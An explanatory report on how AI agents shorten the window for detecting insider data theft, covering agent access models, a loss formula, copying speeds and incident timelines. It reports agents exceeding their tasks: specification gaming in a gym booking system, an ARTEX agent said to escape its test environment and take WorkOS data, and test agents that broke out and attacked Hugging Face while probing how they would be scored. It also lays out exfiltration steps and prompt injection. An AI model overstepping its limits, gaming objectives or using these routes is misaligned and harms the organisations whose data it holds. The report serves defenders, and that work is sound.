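# Data theft at machine speed: how AI agents change the time available to detect and stop insider incidents

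## What is an insider incident, and what is the response window?

An insider incident is harm to an organisation through access that the organisation itself granted. Examples include a salesman copying the customer list before he joins a competitor, a clerk mailing a payroll file to the wrong address, and a thief signing in with an engineer's password. Organisations now also grant access to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database client, and reading each result before choosing the next step. An agent that can look up one customer in a database can often start copying all the customer records, and may finish within minutes. The response window is the time between the first unauthorised read and the moment after which nobody can prevent the loss.

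### Four forms of insider

In official definitions, an insider is a person. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or who has knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. The harm they might do ranges from espionage to workplace violence, and includes data theft.

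Malicious employees take data for gain or to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Sometimes criminals outside the organisation recruit them, which CISA calls a collusive threat. Careless employees mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accident, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Carl Windsor, who heads security at the vendor Fortinet, attributes most insider data loss to routine slips of this sort. The same article reports that CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

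A hijacked account is one that an outsider uses with an insider's valid credentials. CISA's page does not list it as a type of insider threat, which is reasonable because the organisation never trusted the thief. INSA, a US association for intelligence and national security, does count stolen credentials as a source of insider risk, alongside deliberate acts and accidental mistakes. Morey Haber of the vendor BeyondTrust makes the same division in SecureWorld.

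The remaining form is an AI agent that exceeds or misreads its task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its international partners, treats an agent's privileges and its behaviour as separate risks. An insider incident of this form requires both permissions wide enough to reach the data and an action that nobody asked for. In August 2026 ASD warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user intended, which is known as specification gaming. ASD was responding to a minor incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes too far ahead. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.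 Nobody reported a theft of data, so the case illustrates only the behaviour.

CISA has not yet widened its definition of an insider to include AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to deceive employees but not the risk from AI systems that hold access themselves. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity vendor SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld that machine accounts and AI agents should now count as insiders. Most people pressing for the wider definition sell products that would address this risk, which is a reason for caution about how common such incidents are, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the definition.

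Counting all four forms together makes practical sense because, as Booth observes, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account when someone or something uses legitimate credentials. The log shows an authorised account reading records, whoever or whatever is behind it. An agent can also be used in any of the other three forms. For example, a malicious employee may direct one, and so may a thief who has taken over the employee's account.

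Evidence about one form of insider incident only partly applies to another, though. An intruder and an employee who use the same account copy data through the same systems, so copying speeds measured for one apply fairly well to the other. Other timings apply poorly, because the intruder usually has to search for the data and may be detected by signing in from an unfamiliar place, while the employee knows where the data is and signs in from her desk. It is also easier to decide to lock out an intruder than a colleague.

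### How an agent gets access

An agent can use the access of a person who has already logged in, or it can have its own account. Microsoft's documentation for its Entra identity service calls agents that work on behalf of a signed-in user "assistive". After the user signs in to an application, the application passes the user's access token, a short-lived digital pass that lets software act for a user or service, to the agent service. The agent service exchanges it for a new token that, according to Microsoft, carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. The agent can reach only what the user is allowed to reach and has consented to share, and the new token shows that an agent is acting.

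ISACA, an association of IT auditors, published a sponsored post (from a source with something to sell) claiming that in many organisations agents simply run with the permissions of the employee who uses them and can act without approval. If an agent has no identity of its own, investigators may be unable to tell its actions from the employee's.

An agent that runs in the background, with nobody signed in, needs a machine identity, which is an account used by software rather than a person, such as a service account. In Microsoft's scheme, the agent's identity holds no credentials. Instead, a parent object called the blueprint holds them and obtains access tokens for every agent identity that administrators create from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that theft of the blueprint's credentials may therefore affect all of those agents at once.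 The thief could then read everything that any of them is allowed to read. Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary user account instead, because access policies written for people do not apply to it correctly and detection of suspicious activity gets worse.

How to do any of this well was still an open question in early 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to grant an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also asked how to trace those actions to the human who authorised them, and how to judge whether a user may see what an agent has pieced together from several sources. Another of their topics was prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions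 in material that the agent reads. If the agent follows them, the outsider is in effect using a hijacked account.

### An ordinary case

In this invented example, which involves no AI, an account manager is about to leave for a competitor. She looks after 400 customers, but the sales system lets her open any record in a table of 10 million. At 14:00 she starts to export other customers' records, at about 1,000 a minute. Her first export is the first unauthorised read, although every permission check passes.

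The sales system logs each export and forwards its log every ten minutes to the central log system. This system, known as a SIEM (security information and event management), gathers records from many sources so that software can search and compare them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to incident response (SP 800-61, revision 3), recommends that organisations constantly transfer logs to a small number of servers for this purpose. The first record of the export reaches the SIEM at 14:10.

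At 14:20 she uploads a file to her personal cloud storage. This is exfiltration, the movement of data to a place its owner has not authorised. The company's data-loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing mail, uploads and file transfers for sensitive content, detects the customer numbers in the file. Administrators have set it to record such uploads without blocking them, because blocking had interrupted too much legitimate work. The record goes to the central log system with the others.

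Once an hour the system compares each account's activity with its behavioural baseline, a statistical record of what is normal for that account. The account manager normally opens a few dozen records a day. At 15:00 the comparison shows tens of thousands, and the system raises an alert.

The alert goes to the security operations team, the analysts who review alerts and start the response. An analyst picks it up at 15:20 and has to rule out a false alarm, an alert triggered by legitimate activity. The sales director may have asked for a large report, but he or she is in a meeting. Because the suspect is a colleague, the analyst also calls human resources and the legal department. CISA encourages this kind of joint handling and advises building teams from security, legal, human resources and operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. At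 16:30 they agree to cut off the suspect's access. An administrator disables her account and ends her open session, which stops the export at 16:40. Any action that stops further loss is called containment.

She has taken 160,000 records, or 1.6% of the table, in two hours and forty minutes. The incident is serious, but she has not taken the other 98.4%.

### The incident-response cycle

Nelson and colleagues use the US federal law definition of an incident, which is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or one that violates security or acceptable-use policies. Their examples all describe attackers, none of whom is clearly an employee, but the clause on policy violations covers the account manager even though nobody broke in.

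The cycle has six functions. Three are preparation: Govern sets policy and says who may do what, Identify establishes what the organisation has and what threatens it, and Protect puts safeguards in place. The other three are the response itself. In Detect, staff and software find and analyse possible attacks. In Respond, staff confirm, prioritise and contain the incident, and in Recover, they restore what it damaged. The organisation applies lessons from each function to all six as soon as it learns them.

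NIST's 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and that a separate team usually finished with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Those times cover the whole clean-up, but the response window closes far earlier, somewhere between Detect and the first containment step of Respond, and nothing done in Recover can bring copied data back.

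In the guide, Nelson and colleagues note that signs of an incident may become more obvious as it goes on, but by then its impact may be much larger. They also warn that it can be dangerous to delay by deliberately letting an attacker continue in an isolated environment to gather evidence, as some organisations do, and advise response teams to consult their lawyers first.

### How much data is lost

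A simple model connects these delays to the loss:

loss = min(D, r × T)

D is the amount of data within reach of the account, r is the rate of copying, and T is the response time. The loss grows at the rate r until containment takes effect or until there is nothing left to take, whichever comes first. The response time is itself a sum:

T = log delay + detection delay + decision time + time to take effect

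The log delay runs from the first unauthorised read until the record of that read reaches the system that analyses the logs. The detection delay runs from then until the alert, and the decision time from the alert until a person or software orders containment. The last term is the time from that order until it takes effect. For the account manager, the four terms were 10, 50, 90 and 10 minutes, so T was 160 minutes.

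If each of the table's 10 million rows takes up 1 kB, the table holds 10 GB, and an AI agent copying 100 MB a second would copy all of it in 100 seconds. The first log record would still be waiting for its ten-minute transfer. These numbers are illustrative, and a real database may not deliver data that fast.

| Response time T | Rows lost at 1,000 rows a minute (the account manager) | Rows lost at 100 MB/s (the agent) |
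|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 500 | 3 million |
| 100 seconds | about 1,700 | 10 million (all) |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 10 million (all) |
| 160 minutes | 160,000 | 10 million (all) |

In this model the response window is D divided by r. For the account manager it is 10,000 minutes, nearly a week of uninterrupted copying, and any reduction in T within that week saves records. For the agent it is 100 seconds. A company that cut its response time from 160 minutes to five would still save nothing. Once the response time is below 100 seconds, each further second cut would save 100,000 rows, and lowering r would also reduce the loss. Lowering D caps the loss however slow the response is.

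The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats every row as equally valuable, but an agent that can pick out the most sensitive records first would do most of the harm early. It assumes the rate is constant and independent of T, although a sudden bulk copy is more conspicuous than a slow one and may trigger the alert sooner. It also counts a row as lost once the agent has read it. If the agent first collects the data on a machine the organisation controls, the window stays open until the data leaves that machine for somewhere outside the organisation's control.

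## How fast can an AI agent copy a database?

The 100 seconds in the last example assume a speed of 100 MB a second. Whether an agent can reach that speed depends mostly on the data's path. On the direct route, the agent issues a command and the data flows from the database to its destination without passing through the language model. On the model route, the model reads the records itself, and the same table takes between four and 21 hours at the standard limits for one large AI provider's current mid-priced models.

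### The direct route

An agent with shell access can copy a table with two commands, one that has the database client write the table to a file and one that uploads the file. The model writes perhaps a hundred tokens and reads a line or two of confirmation, but the 10 million rows never pass through it. The speed of the copy therefore depends on whichever is slowest: the database server's disk, the network, the destination, or any export cap the platform sets.

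Copying at 100 MB a second uses 800 megabits a second, most of the capacity of a one-gigabit line. Over an office connection that uploads at 100 megabits a second, the 10 GB table would take 13 minutes and 20 seconds. Over a ten-gigabit link between two data centres, it would take eight seconds if the disks could read and write that fast. These times would be the same whether an employee or an agent typed the two commands.

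Some warnings go much further. *AI Agents Present Novel Insider Threat Vector, Security Leaders Unprepared*, an online summary of a BankInfoSecurity article, *AI Agents Present Novel Insider Threat Vector, Security Leaders Unprepared*

One paper claims that agents can exfiltrate terabytes of data in milliseconds. Copying one terabyte in one millisecond would require 10^15 bytes a second, ten million times the 100 MB a second assumed here. At the assumed speed, a terabyte takes two hours and 47 minutes, and only 100 rows can be copied in a millisecond. Even a 100-gigabit line would need 80 seconds for the terabyte. An agent can start a very large copy with one short command, but that doesn't make the copy run faster.

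### The model route

Sometimes the model has to read the records itself, either because it must interpret free-text notes or because its tools return query results only into its conversation. At about four characters per token, a 1 kB row is 250 tokens and the whole table of 10 million rows is 2.5 billion.

AI providers limit how much text a customer may send. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the lowest standard tier may send 2 million input tokens a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, and another 2 million to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. The middle tier allows 5 million and the highest 10 million. Reading the table with one of these models would therefore take 20 hours and 50 minutes on the lowest tier, 8 hours and 20 minutes on the middle tier, and 4 hours and 10 minutes on the highest.

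Running 100 agents in parallel does not get around these limits, because they apply to the whole organisation. Spreading the work over several models helps, since most have separate limits. A customer on the highest tier who used every Claude model in Anthropic's table at once could send 88 million tokens a minute and finish in 28 minutes. The copying could take longer, because Anthropic does not guarantee these speeds and restricts sudden jumps in use. It could also be faster, because Anthropic grants some customers higher limits by arrangement.

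Cost also limits copying. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading the table would cost about $250 with Haiku 5.5, $5,000 with Sonnet 5.5 and $10,000 with Opus 5.5. The Haiku price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the agent would have to divide the table into at least 25,000 prompts of 400 rows each. The two lower tiers have monthly spending caps of $500 and $1,000, which would stop Sonnet and Opus before they had read the whole table. On the lowest tier, Opus would reach the cap after about an hour, with 5% of the table read.

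The model route is slowest when the model has to retype the records, for example into an email. Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At that speed, it would retype 21 rows in the 100 seconds the direct route takes to copy the whole table.

| How the data moves | Time for the whole table | Rows lost if the response time is 160 minutes |
|---|---|---|
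| Direct route at 100 MB a second | 100 seconds | 10 million (all) |
| One model reads 10 million tokens a minute | 4 hours 10 minutes | 6.4 million |
| One model reads 5 million tokens a minute | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3.2 million |
| One model reads 2 million tokens a minute | 20 hours 50 minutes | 1.3 million |
| One copy of Opus 5 retypes 52.8 tokens a second | 548 days | about 2,000 |

A response that takes 160 minutes would still stop a model reading at these limits from copying between a third and seven-eighths of the table. But a response that slow gives no protection when the valuable part of the data is small. The 160,000 records that the account manager took come to 40 million tokens, which a model could read in 4 to 20 minutes. With Haiku 5.5, this would cost about $4.

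An agent can also combine the routes by reading the table names and a few sample rows, which takes seconds, and then exporting whatever looks valuable without reading the rest. Even the little that the model reads may count as exfiltration if an employee has connected the agent to a personal AI account that her employer never approved.

### Screens and commands

The direct route normally requires a command line or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An agent confined to a graphical interface works more like a person. It takes a screenshot, the model reads the image and chooses a click or keystroke, and the agent takes another screenshot to see what happened. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) timed this cycle on 1,000 desktop tasks. Each cycle took 16.5 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 20.8 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

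On 343 tasks that suited both methods, Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds on average through the screen and 141 seconds from the command line. It succeeded in 73% of tasks through the screen and 67% from the command line. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, found a smaller difference in time on 440 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 346 seconds through the screen and 249 from the command line, while Sonnet 4.6 took 245 and 209. They let the command-line agents make changes only through ready-made commands for each application, whereas Wei and colleagues also let theirs write scripts. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, and a data thief's agent would be free to write scripts.

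Test software causes some of the delay. *cua-speedrun* (2026) breaks down the time for a single click in one test environment: 2.8 seconds, of which 2.1 were fixed waits that a faster design could shorten. But that is a small part of a 16-second cycle, and most of the rest is presumably the model reading and choosing. The accuracy of the two methods has meanwhile converged. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026)

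Agents given the same model and tasks scored within four points of each other whether they used a screen or an API.

The difference is larger for bulk copying than for everyday office tasks. If a screen shows 50 rows, an agent that reads one screen every 16.5 seconds gets through about 180 rows a minute, less than a fifth of the account manager's speed, and would need 38 days to read the table. People can still be much quicker at office tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which would take a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds. If there is an export button, the agent can instead start a direct copy with one click. GPT-5.4 averaged 19 steps per task in the tests by Wei and colleagues, so it might take about five minutes to find and press the button.

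### The work around the copy

Copying is often the shortest part of a theft. The thief also has to find the data, learn how the database is organised, choose what to take, deal with errors and package the result. An agent can shorten all of these steps.

In May 2026, the security vendor Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an agent copied an internal database in under two minutes (Clark, 2026, *AI agent at the wheel*). The intruder came from outside and used a stolen key, so this was a hijacked account. Clark infers from the form of the commands that an AI agent wrote them during the attack. The agent searched the machine for credentials, found the database password in a file and used it in its next commands, without needing a person to read the output and copy the password across.

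Nothing on the machine showed which application the database belonged to. The agent listed the tables and then copied six of them, including "credential", "api_key" and "user". Clark thinks the agent guessed the structure from general knowledge of similar applications, though it may have just read the list it had requested. Either way, nobody had to study the schema (the layout of tables and columns) beforehand. The agent also cut off some of the output after 30 or 40 lines, according to Clark to save space in the model's limited working memory.

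A script stops when it hits an error its programmer didn't plan for, but an agent can read the error message and try something else. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reports that in another attack that Sysdig attributes to an AI agent, the agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. Clark found none of the individual techniques in that attack new or sophisticated.

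Packaging means compressing the files, splitting them if they are too large and sending them somewhere. An agent can write the commands to do this from a plain request. In demonstrations, the insider-risk vendor DTEX used simple prompts to exfiltrate data after as little as 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, according to SC Media's *AI tools pose insider threat risks as integration accelerates*.

How much time this saves depends on who the insider is. The account manager already knows the data, so an agent would mainly save her time on the technical work. A thief who has only her password would save time at every step.

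### Did scripts already do this?

Scripts and export tools copied databases in minutes long before AI agents existed. If a person using these tools is just as fast as an agent, it is unclear what agents have changed. The thefts through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 are a good test because one victim published a timeline accurate to the second.

Drift is a website chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Attackers stole the credentials for these connections from Salesloft, the company behind Drift. The chatbot had legitimate access to the records, so the attackers hijacked what this report calls a machine identity, but the chatbot itself took no part in the copying.

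The network company Cloudflare (2025) found that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of August 12 and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days the attacker looked up the structure of the customer-support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked how many requests the system would allow. The attacker counted the cases on August 16. The next day the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a bulk export that took three minutes and 22 seconds, from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide the evidence.

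Ordinary software was enough for both the speed and the scale of the copying. Neither Cloudflare nor Google's investigators mention an AI agent in it. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports a Google analyst's statement that the attacker used a Python tool to automate the theft at each target, and that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attacker did not need to choose carefully what to copy. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the attacker searched the data for passwords and keys after exporting it, when the victims could no longer interrupt the search.

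The export's speed did not decide the outcome at Cloudflare either. An export a thousand times slower would have taken 56 hours and still finished before Salesloft cut the connections on August 20. Cloudflare learned of the theft only on August 23.

The timeline supports the objection less when it comes to preparation. Four days and 13 hours passed between the first login and the end of the export, and the export took only about three minutes of that. In principle, Cloudflare had more than four days to notice an intruder exploring its records. An employee who knew the system could have skipped the exploration, and an agent might have finished it in minutes. It is uncertain how much time an agent would have saved, because the recorded activity came in short bursts and the attacker may have spent the gaps on other victims or waiting.

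Clark responds to the objection by arguing that agents change the cost of an attack more than what attackers can do: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." Somebody has to write and test a script for each kind of target, whereas an agent works out the commands as it goes, for the price of the model tokens. In the Drift thefts, one tool could work against hundreds of victims because they all used Salesforce, with the same commands and standard record types. Attackers can't reuse a tool this way on a database that a company has built for itself.

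This matters more for insiders than for professional thieves. A criminal group can reuse one script on hundreds of victims, but an employee usually steals from one employer and may not know how to write a script. With an agent, she can take the direct route for the price of a subscription. The agent helps much less where the system already has an export button, like the one the account manager used.

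## What have tests and real incidents measured?

Hardly anyone has timed data theft by a dishonest employee using an AI agent. The closest examples are two simulations from DTEX in mid-2026, which used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Most other published timings are of attacks by outsiders who signed in with stolen or leaked credentials. These range from under two minutes to five days, partly because investigators chose different start and end points.

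### An employee directing an agent

DTEX's researchers played an employee who uses a feature called Dispatch to send instructions from her phone to Cowork, an AI agent on her office computer. The agent can use her files and any service she has already logged in to. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two of the tasks. In one, the agent took 10 minutes to pack selected files into an archive and send it out through the Cowork app. In the other, it took 24 minutes to open Salesforce in the browser, have Salesforce's own AI assistant summarise the at-risk deals, and paste the summary into a draft Outlook email. DTEX thinks the archive task was quicker because it did not need the browser plugin.

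DTEX timed each task from start to finish, so these minutes include the transfer that ended the archive task. SC Media's report and CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* instead describe them as preparation for exfiltration.

Neither task was a complete theft. The researchers left the email unsent because they already knew the agent could send one. The archive went to Anthropic's servers, which counts as exfiltration only if the employer has not approved the service. The user said which files to collect, so the agent did not have to work out what was worth stealing. DTEX nevertheless concludes that an agent directed from a phone can scout, collect and exfiltrate data and cover its tracks in under half an hour. The two timings support that conclusion for collecting and sending data, but not for scouting or covering tracks. DTEX also gives no file sizes, so readers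 cannot calculate a copying speed from the timings.

It is also unclear whether the agent saved any time. DTEX did not time a person doing the same tasks, and a practised employee could probably paste a Salesforce report into an email in less than 24 minutes. Alex Desmond, who directs DTEX's insider threat research, told CyberScoop that attacks that had taken "a couple of hours" six months earlier now took 10 or 30 minutes, but he gave no measurements for the earlier attacks. DTEX sells software that detects this behaviour, so it benefits if the times look alarming.

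With the agent, the employee didn't have to be at her computer. She could start the task from a train, and the agent would work through her open Salesforce session without needing her password. In the earlier example, the employer took 160 minutes to respond. If the account manager had used an agent this way, either task would have ended long before then.

### Agents that expose their own employer

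Some employers' own agents have exposed data by leaking the credentials that protect it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder. Any password in the command is saved with it, and anyone can read that password once somebody publishes the folder on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

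Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public files of this kind, including the owner's password for a database of medical records. Apiiro checked who had made the changes in 1,105 repositories (project folders with their full history) that exposed real secrets, and found that Claude had co-authored the change to the settings file in 539 of them. Most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 organisations. These are careless insider incidents in which a person approved the command and an agent stored it, and often helped to publish it. Apiiro counted exposed secrets, not thefts, so its figures do not measure how fast anyone used them.

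An outsider can also take over an agent that the employer has installed. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of nx, a package of programming tools. The altered package used an AI tool already on developers' machines to search for credentials. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes the attack on one company, where an employee's code editor had installed the package during a plugin update. The thieves obtained the employee's GitHub access token and began to explore the company's GitHub account two days later. Less than 72 hours after the token was stolen, they had full administrator rights in the company's cloud. They copied files, destroyed production systems and made the company's private code public. The AI tool helped only with the search on the employee's machine, and the thieves used an ordinary open-source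 program to get the later credentials.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, has tested how quickly an agent starts searching for them. Its researchers used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, or authorized attacks that look for a system's weaknesses. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. The researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some of them in old versions of files. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the agent started searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. Some prompts asked only for a security assessment of the repository and didn't mention credentials.

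The test stopped there because the model refused to use what it had found. The result may also not apply to an AI office assistant, because ARTEX is designed to look for weaknesses. But many companies let every developer read most of the internal code, and an employee with this tool could within minutes find any password left in it.

Leaked credentials often remain useful for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. When owners leave credentials active for that long, it makes little difference whether a thief needs five minutes or five days to exploit them.

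### Intrusions that took minutes

Clark gives times to the second for the Sysdig intrusion of May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into an exposed notebook server, a web tool for running code, at 18:23:44 and began collecting credentials half a minute later. The attacker first used a stolen cloud key at 19:26:31. At 19:30:30 the agent logged in to the gateway server that staff use to reach the database, and ran eight short sessions there in 113 seconds. It read the database password at 19:31:40, listed the tables 13 seconds later and sent its last copying command at 19:32:23.

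According to Sysdig's summary, the whole chain took under an hour, but these timestamps span 68 minutes and 39 seconds. Clark also describes a four-minute gap between the theft of the cloud keys and their first use, but his timeline shows 62 minutes. Neither discrepancy affects the 113-second figure, but both show that headline durations in vendors' reports may not match the underlying logs.

Clark doesn't say whether the servers belonged to a customer or were decoys Sysdig set up to attract attackers. A decoy has no security team trying to stop the theft, and its database may hold only a few made-up rows. He also doesn't give the size of the database, and a small one would copy in seconds on almost any connection, so the timing is most useful for the steps before the copy. An employee allowed to use the gateway server would start where the attacker was at 19:30:30. With an agent like this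 one, she could start copying an unfamiliar database within two minutes.

In a case Microsoft published in November 2026, an agent found an application's secret on GitHub and used it to sign in as a service principal, a machine identity that Microsoft's cloud gives to applications. Five minutes after the search began, the agent started to take data from Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong interface version, and Help Net Security reports that the agent succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

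The article attributes the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The five-minute period ended when the agent began to take data, so it does not measure how long the theft lasted or how much the victim lost. It also includes a search of public code that an insider would not need. Infobae reports that Microsoft observed this duration in one case and did not present it as an average.

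Microsoft has also described an attack by a group it calls Storm-3168, which took control of two service principals at one company. The group used one to map the company's cloud, making more than 300 successful lookups over about 15.5 hours. It used the other for more than 150 attempts to destroy resources or collect credentials, all within 35 minutes. More than 100 of these were attempts to delete storage accounts, made within about seven minutes. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that most of the targeted accounts were lost, although locks and deletion protection blocked some of the attempts.

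On average, the group made a lookup every three minutes and tried to delete a storage account every four seconds. Deleting an account takes one short command no matter how much data it holds, so the seven minutes are a poor guide to how fast data can be stolen. The group collected storage access keys, which could have let it copy data later, but Biometric Update gives no figure for stolen data.

Microsoft calls these attacks "agentic-driven" in the title of its report. According to Biometric Update, the investigators inferred automation from the timing, the overlapping use of access tokens and the division of tasks between the two identities. An ordinary script could leave the same signs. The stronger reason to suspect an agent is that Storm-3168 was previously known as JADEPUFFER, and Sysdig had found reasoning in plain language in that group's attack code. In the Azure attack, however,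 the attempts to delete SQL databases failed because they used an unsupported version of the interface, much the same error that the agent in the five-minute case corrected in half a minute.

The most dramatic account is also the hardest to check. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* summarises a CNN interview with David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who now responds to incidents for companies. Kennedy described an attack on one of his customers in which more than 30 kinds of agent probed the company at once, using valid usernames and passwords, and found a flaw in its two-factor authentication. They then stole a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system. He said all of this took 14 minutes, and the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. He did not name the customer, and nobody has independently verified the account.

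### Intrusions that took days

Other attacks with similar tools took far longer. In October 2026, an agent running on ARTEX took customer records from WorkOS, a company that makes login software for developers. The agent belonged to a security researcher, who said it had escaped from an isolated test environment. It got in through an internal sales tool that WorkOS had left open to the internet, using a predictable credential meant only for software development.

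WorkOS dates the first confirmed access to October 25, and both the bulk download and its discovery to October 30, according to Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*. The agent therefore had five days before discovery, although it may have used only a small part of that time. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an employee noticed an unusual load on the system only after the download had finished. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that WorkOS had no limit on bulk extraction and that its monitoring did not flag the activity.

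The evidence for this case is unusually good because an outside forensic firm compared the researcher's records of times and requests with WorkOS's logs. The agent came from outside WorkOS and got in with a credential that WorkOS should have disabled. If the researcher's explanation is right, the agent exceeded its task, but nobody has published how it left its test environment.

Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain companies, lost customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) in the same week. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) gives the company's dates. The attacker entered a development system on October 26 through a monitoring tool that still had its default administrator password, then obtained machine credentials and reached production systems on October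 29. Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on October 31. If the company is right that the attacker used ARTEX, an agent can take days rather than minutes to get from first access to valuable data.

The security company Sygnia investigated an attack in which a lone criminal took about 72 hours to get from first access to broad control of a company's Amazon cloud. The attacker obtained an access key through a weak web application, then searched for more credentials, installed back doors, copied databases and disrupted services, all in parallel. Sygnia estimated that this would have taken weeks without AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* reports that Sygnia inferred the use of AI, which it did not observe directly, from signs such as scripts written on the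 spot and several credentials used almost simultaneously from one source. The estimate of weeks may exaggerate the difference AI made, because the thieves who exploited nx also went from a stolen token to administrator rights in under 72 hours, and they used AI only in the opening search.

*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an attack that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The paper gives the case only one sentence and doesn't make clear whether the security company Barracuda was the victim or the investigator.

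In July 2026, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part. On the way, they reached four accounts at four other services. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* explains that they used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The attack took days even with hundreds of agents working together, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored, so their pace may not be a good guide to how quickly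 a thief could take one particular table.

One case allows a rough comparison between people and agents on the same target. Cathedral, a startup that develops offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US government, tried to break into Anthropic under the company's reward scheme for finding security flaws. Its human researchers tried for a few days without success, and its agents then found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

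The comparison is not well controlled, because the agents may have built on what the researchers had already learned. It is even less informative about employees, who already have access, because the hard part for Cathedral was getting in.

### The same speeds without an agent

Attackers have also taken credentials within minutes without any reported use of an AI agent. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 tricked its way into employees' accounts by abusing the self-service password reset. The group copied files from the victims' cloud storage and used the same trick to take over three more accounts (Microsoft, 2026). Once it had access to a Key Vault, it read dozens of secrets within four minutes, according to VPNCentral's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts to steal Microsoft 365 and Azure*. The theft from storage accounts and databases went on for days.

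The agent in Microsoft's November case took five minutes to get to the point where it could start reading a vault. The two durations cover different work, so comparing them does not show which attacker was faster. The other case shows that an intruder not known to have used an agent can steal a vault's contents in minutes.

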